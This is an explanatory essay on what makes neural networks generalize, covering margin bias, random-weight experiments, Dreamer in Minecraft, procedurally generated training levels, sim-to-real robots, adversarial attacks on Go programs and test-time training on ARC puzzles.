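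Suppose training has reached w = 4 and b = −10, which puts the cutoff at 2.5. The emails with 3, 1 and 10 marks then have u = 2, 6 and 30 respectively. Each email's effect on the next step is proportional to e^(−u), which is about 0.14 for the first, 0.0025 for the second and almost zero for the third. The email with 3 marks is closest to the cutoff, so it has the most influence, and it pushes the cutoff down towards 2. As the weights grow, ever smaller differences in distance from the cutoff produce large differences in influence, and the cutoff approaches 2, halfway between 1 and 3.

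Soudry and colleagues proved the general result in 2018: on separable data, the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example (recounted in Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026). Other researchers have extended this result in some form to deep networks.

Unlike in the two-weight example, the starting point makes no difference in the limit, because the weights grow until their initial values are negligible. The preference also reduces the average error somewhat. If the true cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3, a cutoff of 2 is off by 0.5 on average, while one picked at random from that range is off by 0.67.

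Designers still influence the result by choosing the error measure. With squared error and targets of 1 for spam and −1 for other emails, gradient descent on the same three emails ends with a cutoff of 2.64, because the email with 10 marks now affects the cutoff too. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, doesn't necessarily approach the widest margin either.

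### Changing how the examples combine

The coherent-gradients account described earlier is less exact but is meant to cover all networks. On this account, networks generalize because of the way gradient descent averages the examples' gradients. According to Chatterjee and Zielinski, this also explains why stopping early can help: once the network has fitted the examples that share a pattern, their gradients fade, so the later steps mostly fit a few unusual examples.

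If the averaging is responsible, changing it should change how well the model generalizes. Chatterjee and Zielinski propose replacing the average with something less sensitive to single examples, such as the median. In their six-weight "real" dataset, each of the first four weights matters to only one of the four training examples, so the median gradient for those weights is zero and they never move. All four examples move the shared weight in the same direction, and it goes to 1. The model then outputs the correct value of −1 for the held-out example, while ordinary gradient descent gave −0.8. In the "random" dataset, the median is zero for every weight, so the model learns nothing and can't memorize the examples. Chatterjee and Zielinski report that similar changes also reduce memorization in real networks.

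Only the procedure changes in this comparison, not the data or the model, so the procedure accounts for the difference. However, the dataset's designer supplied the shared feature as a ready-made input. In a deep network, the architecture helps determine which examples have similar gradients.

In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose a similar mechanism to explain how circuits, parts of a network that carry out a particular job, emerge in large language models. But even if the mechanism is real, other ways of fitting the data might generalize just as well.

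### Drawing the weights at random

Researchers have compared gradient descent with methods that don't use gradients to find out how much it contributes to generalization. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training one image network with 11 gradient methods and 2 gradient-free ones. With every method, the trained network generalized far better than a linear model, which suggested that the choice of optimizer wasn't the main cause of the generalization.

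In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues went further and removed the optimizer almost entirely. Their "guess and check" method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network labels every training example correctly. They used a version of LeNet, a small image network, with over 10,000 weights. It had to distinguish two classes of pictures from either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, with between 2 and 32 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures.

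The training sets were so small because the odds of guessing every label correctly fall quickly as pictures are added. A random labelling of 16 pictures in two classes is right once in 65,536 tries, and a random labelling of 32 pictures about once in 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues also confirmed that the same network can label all the training pictures correctly and all 10,000 test pictures incorrectly. Guess and check could have found such a solution, but they reported that its accuracy on new pictures was comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent.

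They explained this with the volume hypothesis, the idea that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more volume than those that don't. If so, gradient descent doesn't need a bias toward settings that generalize, because nearly any fit it finds will generalize well.

According to the slides for a talk on this work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the two methods performed similarly only when the researchers compared networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights to make the losses comparable. Without this matching, gradient descent did much better. The researchers matched losses because most of the networks found by guessing had higher losses. But if gradient descent tends to find lower-loss solutions, and these generalize better, then matching on loss removes part of what gradient descent contributes.

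In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and found that the starting weights were another problem. For each method, they collected 2,000 LeNets that correctly labelled the same 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7, then measured the networks' average accuracy on new pictures.

| Method | Weights drawn from | Accuracy on new pictures |
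| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess and check | −1 to 1 | 82.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | −1 to 1, as in the 2023 experiment | 83.6% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | A standard range, scaled to the size of each layer | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights strongly affects gradient descent but makes no difference to guess and check. Doubling all the weights in one layer of this network doubles the scores of both classes, so the same class still wins. But large weights produce large scores, so the loss and its gradients are already tiny once the network gets all 16 pictures right, and training practically stops before the margin can widen. Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared guess and check with gradient descent that had stopped too early.

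Peleg and Hein's result is good evidence that gradient descent contributes something, since both methods used the same data and network. But random drawing, which doesn't favor any of the weights that fit over others, achieved most of the same improvement over chance. A coin toss would get about 50% of these pictures right. Random drawing beat that by about 33 points, and properly started gradient descent beat it by about 46.

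### Proofs for width and depth

Small experiments like these can't show whether the pattern holds for larger networks. In 2025, Alexander and colleagues proved two theorems on this question for a simplified kind of network that reconstructs a table of numbers from partial information. The true table has a simple structure called low rank. In the simplest case, rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the first row is (1, 2) and the second is (3, ?), the missing number must be 6. The network represents the table as a product of several weight matrices. Its depth is the number of matrices, and its width is their inner size.

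The first theorem is that random drawing gets worse as the network gets wider, until a network that fits the training data does no better on the rest of the table than one drawn without looking at the data. This happens because every number in the table is a sum of many random products, and in a very wide network these sums behave like independent random numbers from a bell curve. Keeping only the draws that give approximately 1, 2 and 3 in the known positions therefore leaves the fourth number random.

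Gradient descent doesn't have this problem, at least in the one case for which Alexander and colleagues could cite a full proof. With two layers, very small starting weights and no nonlinear steps, it recovers the table almost perfectly at any width. The proof requires the training data to consist of suitable weighted sums over the whole table, not single entries as in the example above. So in this setting the network needs gradient descent, or something with a similar bias. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proof that such cases exist.

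The second theorem, on depth, gives the opposite result. When many random matrices are multiplied together, some directions are stretched more than others until one dominates, so the product is close to rank one. Since the theorem assumes that the true table has rank one, nearly all deep random networks that fit the data are close to the truth. The chance of a bad one shrinks at least as fast as one over the depth. Gradient descent isn't needed here because the designer's choice of a deep network already makes tables close to rank one more likely, even if the designer doesn't know this.

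Alexander and colleagues also ran small experiments with 5-by-5 tables and 15 measurements, and the results agreed with both theorems. Random drawing got worse as width increased and better as depth increased. Gradient descent did well throughout, though it was less accurate with one of the three activation functions.

Real image networks don't follow the same pattern. Chiang and colleagues found that wider networks did better under random drawing, whereas Peleg and Hein found that width helped gradient descent but made little difference to random drawing. They also found that depth hurt both methods about equally. The theorems don't cover these networks. The width theorem applies only to activation functions that treat positive and negative inputs symmetrically. This excludes the ReLU function used in LeNet, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The theorem also keeps the required training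 accuracy fixed as the width grows, so random drawing might do better under a stricter requirement. The depth theorem applies only to networks with no nonlinear steps.

### With more training data

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained some of the disagreement. Guess and check had been tested on at most 32 examples, while another group had used a method from molecular physics and found support for the volume hypothesis with much more data.

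Guessing is impractical with 600 training examples, so they estimated how many networks there were of each kind. They made the total finite by restricting every weight to 1 or −1. The smallest architecture still has 2 to the power of 75,958 possible networks. Their program moves through these networks by flipping a few weights at a time. As it goes, it updates an estimate of how common each combination of training and test accuracy is, and it tends to avoid combinations it has already visited often. Once it has visited all combinations about equally, the estimate is close to the true count. The longest run took 645 hours.

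Almost all networks with perfect training accuracy have a test accuracy close to a single value, so drawing one of them at random would give about that accuracy. The table compares this value with the test accuracy from gradient descent for the smallest network. There are ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Training examples | Random drawing | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
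| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the data increase. The gap shrank with more data in most of their comparisons, but for a deeper network on MNIST it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points as the number of examples rose from 300 to 600.

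But a gap measured in percentage points tends to shrink anyway as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the ratio of random drawing's errors to gradient descent's rose from 1.7 with 30 examples to 2.2 with 600, while on Fashion-MNIST it fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So the advantage of gradient descent may fade with more data, but 600 examples are too few to tell, and networks with only two possible values per weight are unusual and need a modified version of gradient descent. The effects of width and depth were no clearer than before. The wider network did better under random drawing in five of six comparisons, and the deeper one in three of six.

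In October 2026, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result for ordinary weights that can take any value within a range. They consider ReLU networks of width W and depth D, and suppose that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, would be enough to explain the data. They then pick a large network at random from all those that fit the n training examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that its chance of being wrong on a new case is, with high probability, at most about

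(w × d × W × D) / n

Doubling the width W roughly quadruples the number of weights in a large network, but only doubles the number of examples needed to keep this bound the same.

The proof works because a small network fits inside a large one in a huge number of ways. If the connections from the spare units to the units in use are close to zero, the spare units' other weights can take almost any value without affecting the output. Only a small share of the weights then has to be right, so networks that behave like the small one occupy a large volume in the space of possible weights. With enough examples, networks that fit the data but fail on new cases occupy a much smaller volume.

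This agrees better with Alexander and colleagues' width theorem than it may appear to, because Madhow and Wang's bound also gets worse as the network gets wider if the number of examples stays the same. Random drawing can therefore fail in a very wide network with little data and succeed when there is plenty. The bound allows for some wrong labels, but if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound is roughly that share multiplied by the width, so for a network 100 units wide it is useful only if fewer than about 1% of labels are wrong. Madhow and Wang don't compare random drawing with gradient descent, so gradient descent might still need far fewer examples.

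### How much credit the designer keeps

These results weaken the claim that gradient descent contributes nothing to generalization. Peleg and Hein kept the pictures and the network the same, and accuracy rose from 82.8% to 96.3% when they used gradient descent instead of drawing weights at random. Sutton offered no experiment that separates the algorithm's contribution from the researchers', but Peleg and Hein's comes close. The tendency toward wide margins wasn't designed either, since people had used gradient descent for decades before Soudry and colleagues proved that it had this tendency.

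Gradient descent also makes it possible to find a model that fits the training data. Even if a randomly chosen model that fit the data were just as good, nobody could find one by guessing for 50,000 pictures in ten classes, because a random labelling gets them all right only once in 10^50,000 tries. Sutton could accept this, since he agrees that gradient descent solves the problem it is given.

Other parts of the designer objection are stronger. Much of the ability to generalize is already in the architecture and data that people chose when gradient descent starts. The extra 13.5 points also depended on the scale people chose for the starting weights, and nearly all of that gain disappeared when the researchers chose a bad scale. But that choice isn't specific to the digits 0 and 7. The standard scale depends on the size of the layers, and people use the same rule for all kinds of problems.

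The volume of good solutions also can't replace the designer's judgement about the problem. Pakman and colleagues point out that generalizing well depends on the right answers for new cases, not just on the training set. If those answers were different, the solutions that fit the training set would take up the same volume, but most of them would get the new cases wrong.

These experiments all tested networks on new cases of the same kind as the training cases. For example, a network trained to tell 0 from 7 had to label more pictures of 0 and 7 from the same collection. Sutton's main complaint was about transfer from one situation to another, and a preference for wide margins among handwritten digits is little evidence for or against that complaint.

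## Does training in many simulations carry over to situations outside them?

Simulations test transfer more directly than handwritten digits do. Designers can generate thousands of different worlds, train a network in some of them, and then try it in others or on a physical robot. They hope that gradient descent over enough of these worlds will produce a network that also copes with situations outside them. The best-known recent case is Dreamer, a Google DeepMind program that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. *Nature* published the work in April 2025.

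### How Dreamer learned to find diamonds

A Minecraft player explores a three-dimensional world of blocks, which the game generates at random for each new game. Diamonds lie deep underground, and mining them requires an iron pickaxe. To make one, a player has to cut wood, build a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine iron ore, and smelt it in a furnace. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

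*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes three networks that train together. The world model compresses each picture from the game into a short code and learns to predict the next code from the earlier ones and the agent's actions. It also predicts rewards. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation.

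The actor and critic practice on the world model's predictions instead of in the game. Each imagined episode starts from a moment the agent experienced and runs for about 15 steps, which in Minecraft is less than a second. Rewards beyond those steps influence the actor through the critic. Suppose an imagined episode starts in front of a tree and ends with a log and a reward. The critic raises its estimate of future reward for standing in front of a tree. Later imagined episodes that end in front of a tree then count as good, so the actor learns to walk towards trees. When Dreamer plays the real game, the actor chooses its moves directly, without imagining anything first.

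This method relies on generalization during the training run. The agent often hasn't taken the imagined actions at that moment, so the world model has to predict their results from other experiences. If its predictions are wrong, the actor practices on a game that differs from the real one.

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, with nearly the same configuration. The network had 12 million weights for the simulated robots and 200 million for the other tasks, and the number of gradient steps per step of play varied with how much play each benchmark allowed. Sharing settings across tasks is hard because rewards can be thousands of times larger in one game than in another, and settings that suit one scale fail on the other. Dreamer therefore handles rewards on a roughly logarithmic scale, where 20 becomes about 3 and a million becomes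 about 14.

The table compares Dreamer with PPO, a standard algorithm that the researchers also ran with fixed settings, and with one other method per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Dreamer | PPO | Another method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari, 57 games (median score, human gamer = 100) | 830 | 180 | 693 (MuZero) |
| ProcGen, 16 games with random levels (normalized mean) | 66.0 | 42.8 | 64.9 (PPG) |
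| DMLab, 30 tasks in 3D mazes and rooms (% of human score, capped) | 71.4 | 35.9 | 66.3 (IMPALA, with ten times the data) |
| BSuite, exploration tests (0 to 1) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.68 (Boot DQN) |
| Minecraft (about 12 is the maximum) | 9.1 | 5.1 | 7.1 (IMPALA) |

For Minecraft, the researchers trained ten Dreamer agents for 100 million steps each, using the default settings. Each run took about nine days on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running in parallel. All ten agents found at least one diamond, while none of the agents trained with the PPO, IMPALA or Rainbow algorithms found any. Even at the end of training, though, Dreamer found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

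### What the designers supplied

In each episode, Dreamer got a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Its input included a record of which items it had already obtained.

Hafner and colleagues also followed earlier work in speeding up block-breaking. In the ordinary game, a player breaks a block by holding down a button, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Dreamer picks each action partly at random, and about 1% of its choices are completely random. So even if the actor always favored holding the button, it would hold it for 200 steps in a row only about one time in seven. Their version of the game also had single actions for crafting and kept the jump key pressed long enough for a jump to work.

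A successor, Dreamer 4, had less help with crafting, because it had to use the game's own menus with a mouse and keyboard. But *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) explains that it had a new kind of help, as it learned from a fixed dataset of recorded experience and a set sequence of prompts guided it towards the diamond.

The other algorithms got the same 12 rewards and never found a diamond, so the rewards alone weren't enough. In another experiment, on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the rewards or the pictures from shaping the world model's codes. Blocking the pictures hurt performance much more, so the codes were useful mostly because the model learned to predict what the agent would see, which doesn't require rewards.

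The exploration tests suggest that the 12 rewards still mattered a great deal. In one test, Deep Sea, the agent has to make a long series of correct moves before it gets a sizeable reward. Dreamer scored 0.00 and Boot DQN, an algorithm built for exploration, scored 1.00. Minecraft without the eleven intermediate rewards would have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. A run with a reward for the diamond alone would show how much the intermediate rewards contributed.

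### The argument over "without being taught"

In April 2025, Hacker News users argued about the result under the headline *DeepMind program finds diamonds in Minecraft without being taught*, and much of the discussion was about the phrase "without being taught".

One commenter, toxik, wrote that such work is "99.9% about engineering the environment and rewards", and complained that the agent couldn't even learn to hold down a button. Another argued that anyone who codes a reward for each step towards a diamond is teaching the program how to get one, and called the headline unethical. Hafner had told reporters that Dreamer improves "without a human having to tell it exactly what to do". ks1723 made the objection more carefully, arguing that the word "exactly" was crucial because humans tell it implicitly through the rewards.

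Others replied that people get help too. wongarsu pointed out that human players are also rewarded for these steps as they learn the game. Two commenters said they had clicked repeatedly on a block or tree when they first played because they didn't know they had to hold the button, and one gave up after ten minutes.

Hafner, posting as danijar, corrected a reader who thought that Dreamer had watched a video explaining how to find diamonds. He wrote that it learned from scratch by playing, without videos or text from the internet, and that with only 12 rewards it had to discover a lot by itself. When someone asked whether it could collect the same reward repeatedly, he explained that only the first item of each kind counts in each world. He agreed that it was surprising that such sparse rewards were enough, and thought it helped that Dreamer imagined many scenarios in parallel.

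The headline is accurate if "taught" means shown how. Nobody demonstrated the task, and the agent gets the reward for a stone pickaxe only after making one, so the reward doesn't reveal how to make it. But a piano teacher who only says "good" when a pupil gets a passage right is still teaching. Dreamer was taught in that sense, because people who knew the steps to the diamond set its rewards.

Another objection was that this could never work outside games, because the real world has no obvious rewards. Hafner answered that a model trained on images and text could be used to judge from recent pictures whether the agent had completed a task. The designer would then have to describe the task instead of programming a reward, which is less work, but a person would still have to choose the task.

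### What Dreamer generalized to

The strongest evidence is for success in new worlds of the same game. Every Minecraft episode took place in a world Dreamer had never seen, so memorized locations of trees or caves were no use. In Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, Hafner says that a player has to understand what is in front of them because "you can't just memorize a specific strategy". Dreamer collected about nine of the 12 rewards on average. In Chollet's terms, this is local generalization, which means generalization to new cases from a known distribution.

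The results on other games support a claim about the algorithm rather than a trained network. As with AlphaZero, the researchers trained a new network for each task and carried over only the algorithm and its settings, which worked well on most of the benchmarks. Keyon Vafa, a computer scientist at Harvard who was not involved, accurately described the work to Scientific American as "training a single algorithm to perform well across diverse reinforcement-learning tasks". This generality took a lot of engineering. Hafner and colleagues tested their techniques for handling different scales by removing them one at a time, and found that each was critical for some tasks and irrelevant to others. This fits Sutton's remark that researchers try things until they find what works, although Hafner's team did not have to repeat that process for Minecraft.

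Dreamer provides no evidence that a trained agent can use what it learned in one game to play another, because Hafner and colleagues did not test this. They name a single world model across domains as a direction for future research. The magazine article does not make this clear when it describes Dreamer as a step towards machines that apply knowledge from one domain to new situations.

### How many levels are enough

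Minecraft can generate a practically unlimited number of worlds, so Dreamer's results can't show how well it would have done after training on fewer. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues studied this question in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using a simple game they made called CoinRun. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching any obstacles. A program generates each level from a number, so the researchers could control exactly how many levels an agent trained on.

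Researchers trained eight agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply. All nine trained for 256 million steps, so the agents with fewer levels replayed each one more often. The researchers then stopped training the agents and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and the difference was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent with the unlimited supply, which saw about two million levels, did best.

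This is strong evidence that variety itself matters, since the algorithm and the amount of practice stayed the same. It also shows how much variety training can require even for a simple game, whereas a person who had finished 100 levels of CoinRun would hardly notice a change at the 101st.

A deeper network also did better on new levels for every size of training set. With 500 training levels, several standard ways to discourage memorizing helped too, and making the agent act more randomly during training helped most. In a harder version of the game, agents trained on more levels eventually did better even on their training levels, although more examples normally make a training set harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels taught skills that the agents needed for the harder ones.

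In December 2019 Cobbe and some of the same colleagues released ProcGen, which Hafner and colleagues later used to test Dreamer. Dreamer trained on the unlimited set of levels, so its ProcGen scores measure how well it played levels that were nearly all new to it. They don't show how it would have done after training on 500 levels.

Even an unlimited supply of levels covers only what the generator varies. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that goes for the coin and one that simply runs right score the same on every level. A level with the coin on the left would distinguish them, but the generator never makes one. The line and the cubic had the same problem. Cobbe and colleagues mention other researchers' related finding that success on levels designed by people depended strongly on which generators had produced the training levels.

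### From simulated scenes to a physical robot

A physical robot is a harder test, because no simulation reproduces friction, lighting and camera noise exactly. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) describes training a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The model first learned to imitate demonstrations. The researchers then improved it by reinforcement learning in simulated scenes, varying their number and source.

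A model trained on three hand-designed scenes succeeded 96.7% of the time in those scenes, but only 35 to 38% of the time in three other sets of simulated scenes. That is a drop of about 60 percentage points, compared with 27 to 41 points for models trained on three computer-generated scenes, so variety depends on more than the number of scenes. Models trained on 50 to 100 generated scenes succeeded about 79% of the time across the full set of simulated scenes, up from 9.7% for the imitation model they started from.

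The researchers then tested the imitation model and the model trained on 100 simulated scenes on a real robot, in 240 trials across 12 scenes. Partial success, which mainly reflects whether the robot gets hold of the object, rose from 45% with the imitation model to 88.3% with the other. What the model learned in simulation therefore carried over to a physical robot. However, the real-world trials compared a model with the extra training to one without it, so the evidence that training on more scenes is better than training on three comes from the simulated tests.

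Results from other robots are mixed. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) reports that a cup-stacking robot's success on 100 unseen scenes improved steadily as the number of simulated worlds rose from 10 to 1,000, with the total number of demonstrations held at 1,000. When the number of worlds was fixed and demonstrations were added, success rose at first and then leveled off. *Space Robotics Bench* (2025) describes a simulated sample-collecting robot that trained with the same rocks every time. Its performance fell by nearly 50% when it encountered new rocks.

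*MolmoB0T* (2026) found, contrary to expectation, that adding more environments had little effect on how well a robot picked up objects when the number of demonstrations stayed at 50,000. Adding more classes of object helped in simulation but not on the real robot. The paper suggests that variety in shapes and in ways of handling objects matters more than variety in what the room looks like. Each environment also had several rooms, so even the smaller sets may have contained enough different backgrounds. The robot did about equally well with familiar and unfamiliar kinds of object. The paper suggests this may be because the image-and-text model inside the robot had learned about objects before it saw any robot data.

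These results are compatible if variety helps when it covers differences that the network will encounter later and can't already handle. For example, new rocks change how a robot has to grip, but new wallpaper doesn't. However, *MolmoB0T* found out which kinds of variety mattered by training and testing models after the environments had been built.

### Go programs with a blind spot

Simulated robots can fail because a designer left something out of the simulation, but a Go program can't, because a computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly. KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human, learned through self-play, as AlphaZero did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes an adversary, another program trained only to beat KataGo.

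The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but one of the researchers, a weak amateur, could beat the adversary. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo misjudges groups of this shape until it is too late to save them. Extra search doesn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues report that the adversary can win even when KataGo examines up to ten million positions per move. A strong Go player on their team learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

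The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also used the ring to win 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player of its general strength should win practically no games against either program.

A likely explanation is that self-play rarely produced such positions. A program that misjudges rings gets no correction from an opponent that misjudges them too. The network could then be extremely accurate on positions that come up in self-play and wrong about other legal positions. An ordinary held-out test, drawn from more self-play games, would not have revealed this.

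Training on ring positions has made the attack less successful than it was against the undefended KataGo but has not removed the weakness, which suggests that the explanation above is incomplete. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two more of the researchers' adversaries to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers trained one of their earlier adversaries further against a strengthened version. The adversary learned to make a bigger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move.

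The new training data may still have covered too few kinds of ring. The architecture may also be part of the cause. KataGo's network combines information from neighboring points, layer by layer, which may make it hard to learn a general rule about stones that form a loop around a large part of the board. In that case, the network could keep learning to avoid particular rings without learning what they have in common.

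### How much the designer arranges

These cases suggest that a designer doesn't have to foresee every situation a network will handle. Nobody looked through the two million CoinRun levels or planned the Minecraft worlds where Dreamer found diamonds. In a few days, a designer can write a generator that produces more situations than anyone could inspect.

These results support a weaker version of the objection, that a network's reach depends heavily on the range of situations in its training. The CoinRun agents and the robots trained on three scenes both performed better in new situations when their training was more varied. In each case, people chose what to vary. None of these systems detected that its training was too narrow and gathered different data, and an algorithm that did so would be roughly what Sutton meant when he asked for algorithms that cause good generalization.

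But "arranges" overstates how much control designers have. KataGo's designers chose self-play, which can in principle reach any legal position, and the gap in its training on rings was an unintended result of how the two copies happened to play. Wang and colleagues only set up a contest and rewarded winning, and gradient descent found the ring strategy. KataGo's developer could start to repair the weakness only after the adversary had exposed it.

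## What happens when gradient descent is run on the test problem itself

KataGo finished training before anyone attacked it with rings. Some other systems train on each new problem when it arrives, which researchers call test-time training. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) explain that a model that never changes after training has to be ready for every possible input, which limits how good it can be at any one of them. But the model only gets one input at a time, so it could train for each one when it arrives.

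Statisticians were doing a simple version of this in the 1970s. To predict the output at x = 10, for example, they fitted a straight line to only the training points near 10. Each query got its own line, so the predictions could follow a curve.

### A network trained on one puzzle

CompressARC, a program by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University, is not trained before it sees the test problem. It solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the collection of colored grids that Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, all following one hidden rule, and the solver has to produce the output for a new input. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle has a different rule, so it shouldn't be possible to prepare for one in advance. The solver gets two guesses, and a guess counts only if every cell is right.

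In one puzzle, light blue lines divide each grid into boxes. In the output, the top box is red, the bottom blue, the right green, the left yellow and the middle magenta, while the corners stay black. The puzzle has two worked examples and a third input, so five grids are known and one is unknown.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, start with a network of about 76,000 random weights. It takes in random numbers and outputs colors for all six grids. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and the distribution that the random numbers come from, until the network reproduces the five known grids. The loss doesn't include the sixth grid, but the network still outputs colors for it, and those colors are its answer.

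In their blog post *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu show how the prediction for the unknown grid changes during training. By step 50 it had light blue lines in the right places, and by step 150 neighboring cells tended to share a color. At step 200 it had blobs of color that stopped at the lines. By step 350 every box except the middle one had the right color for its direction. By step 1,500 mistakes were uncommon.

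### Why compression might give the right answer

The loss comes from the minimum description length principle, which says that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of them. *MADIL* (2025), which applies the principle to ARC by searching for programs, writes the length as

L(M, E) = L(M) + L(E | M)

where the first term is the length of the model M and the second is what it takes to describe the examples E once the model is known.

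Storing a 10 × 10 grid cell by cell, with ten possible colors, takes 100 × log₂ 10, or about 332 bits. A network that predicts the colors can reduce this number. If it gives the true color of a cell probability p, recording that color takes −log₂ p bits. If p is 0.99 for every cell, the whole grid takes about 1.5 bits.

However, the network also needs information about which puzzle to produce, and it gets this from the random numbers. By default, each of them comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which carries no information about the puzzle. Training can shift a number's mean to μ and change its standard deviation to σ, at a cost in bits of

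(μ² + σ² − 1 − 2 ln σ) / (2 ln 2)

A number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 takes about 5.5 bits to record. CompressARC's loss is the sum of the bits for all such numbers and the bits needed to record the five known grids, with some extra weight on the grids.

Storing a rule once takes less space than storing its results separately for every grid. After training on the puzzle with the boxes, most of the information left in the random numbers described where the lines were and which color went with which direction. The table of colors and directions that helped reproduce the known outputs also gave the right colors for the unknown one.

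The loss leaves out the length of the 76,000 weights, an omission Liao and Gu call "somewhat reckless". A network could therefore store facts about the puzzle in its weights without increasing the loss. Liao and Gu think this happened in another puzzle, where the information in the random numbers dropped sharply between steps 600 and 1,000 while the answer stayed the same. So the loss only partly explains why CompressARC doesn't just memorize the known grids.

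### What the network has built in

The architecture makes memorizing harder. Swapping two colors in the network's random input also swaps them in its output. The weights alone therefore can't treat red and blue differently, so any difference has to come from the random input, where it takes bits to encode. Liao and Gu built in the same symmetry for the order of the examples and for rotations and reflections of the grids.

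They also designed layers for particular operations, such as shifting a grid by one cell or carrying a value across it in one of eight directions. They used ARC's 400 training puzzles to improve the design of these layers, but the network never trains on those puzzles. CompressARC can crop grids, fill in gaps and connect dots with lines. It can't count, rotate a shape or plan a route, and it can extend a pattern only a short way. Liao and Gu believe each ability comes from particular layers they designed for it.

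With 2,000 training steps per puzzle, which take about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, CompressARC solves 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, which are easier. Liao and Gu compare its score with those of other methods:

| Method | Trained on | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U-Net, a standard image network | The puzzle being solved | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | The puzzle being solved | 20% |
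| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, reduced version | Test puzzles | 31% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Training and test puzzles | 40.3% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2024) | Internet-scale data | 87.5% (on a different set of puzzles) |

The U-Net also learned by gradient descent on one puzzle at a time, so gradient descent on the examples isn't enough by itself. But the comparison doesn't show how much CompressARC's architecture contributes, because the U-Net had a different loss and automatically scored zero on puzzles whose input and output grids differ in shape. A hand-written search through possible rules, with no training, scored 40% on another set of ARC puzzles, so knowledge that people put into a program can be enough to solve many of them.

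### Whether the training generalized

CompressARC's correct answers fit the usual definition of generalization, since the loss never used the unknown grid. Which model generalized is less clear, because CompressARC's first guess is roughly the grid that came up most often during training, with grids from before step 150 barely counted. That guess therefore depends on more than 1,800 successive settings of the weights. Someone who thinks that only a trained model generalizes could reply that combining the grids merely removes noise, and that the final weights alone would usually give the same grid.

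The whole program, including its training loop, can also be seen as one fixed function that takes a puzzle and returns a grid. It starts from random weights for each puzzle, so solving one doesn't help it with the next. On this view, the 20% measures how well Liao and Gu's design works on puzzles they didn't use to improve it, which is close to what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization.

Liao and Gu used gradient descent to reproduce the known grids in as few bits as possible, and in one puzzle out of five this also produced the right unknown grid. Sutton would probably credit Liao and Gu for choosing a loss and an architecture that made solving the first problem also solve the second. The U-Net's score supports him to some extent, but they chose the loss and architecture without knowing the answers to the evaluation puzzles.

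### Repairing a single picture

An earlier method, *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017), used the same idea to repair damaged pictures. It trained an image network, starting from about two million random weights, to reproduce one damaged picture, using no other pictures.

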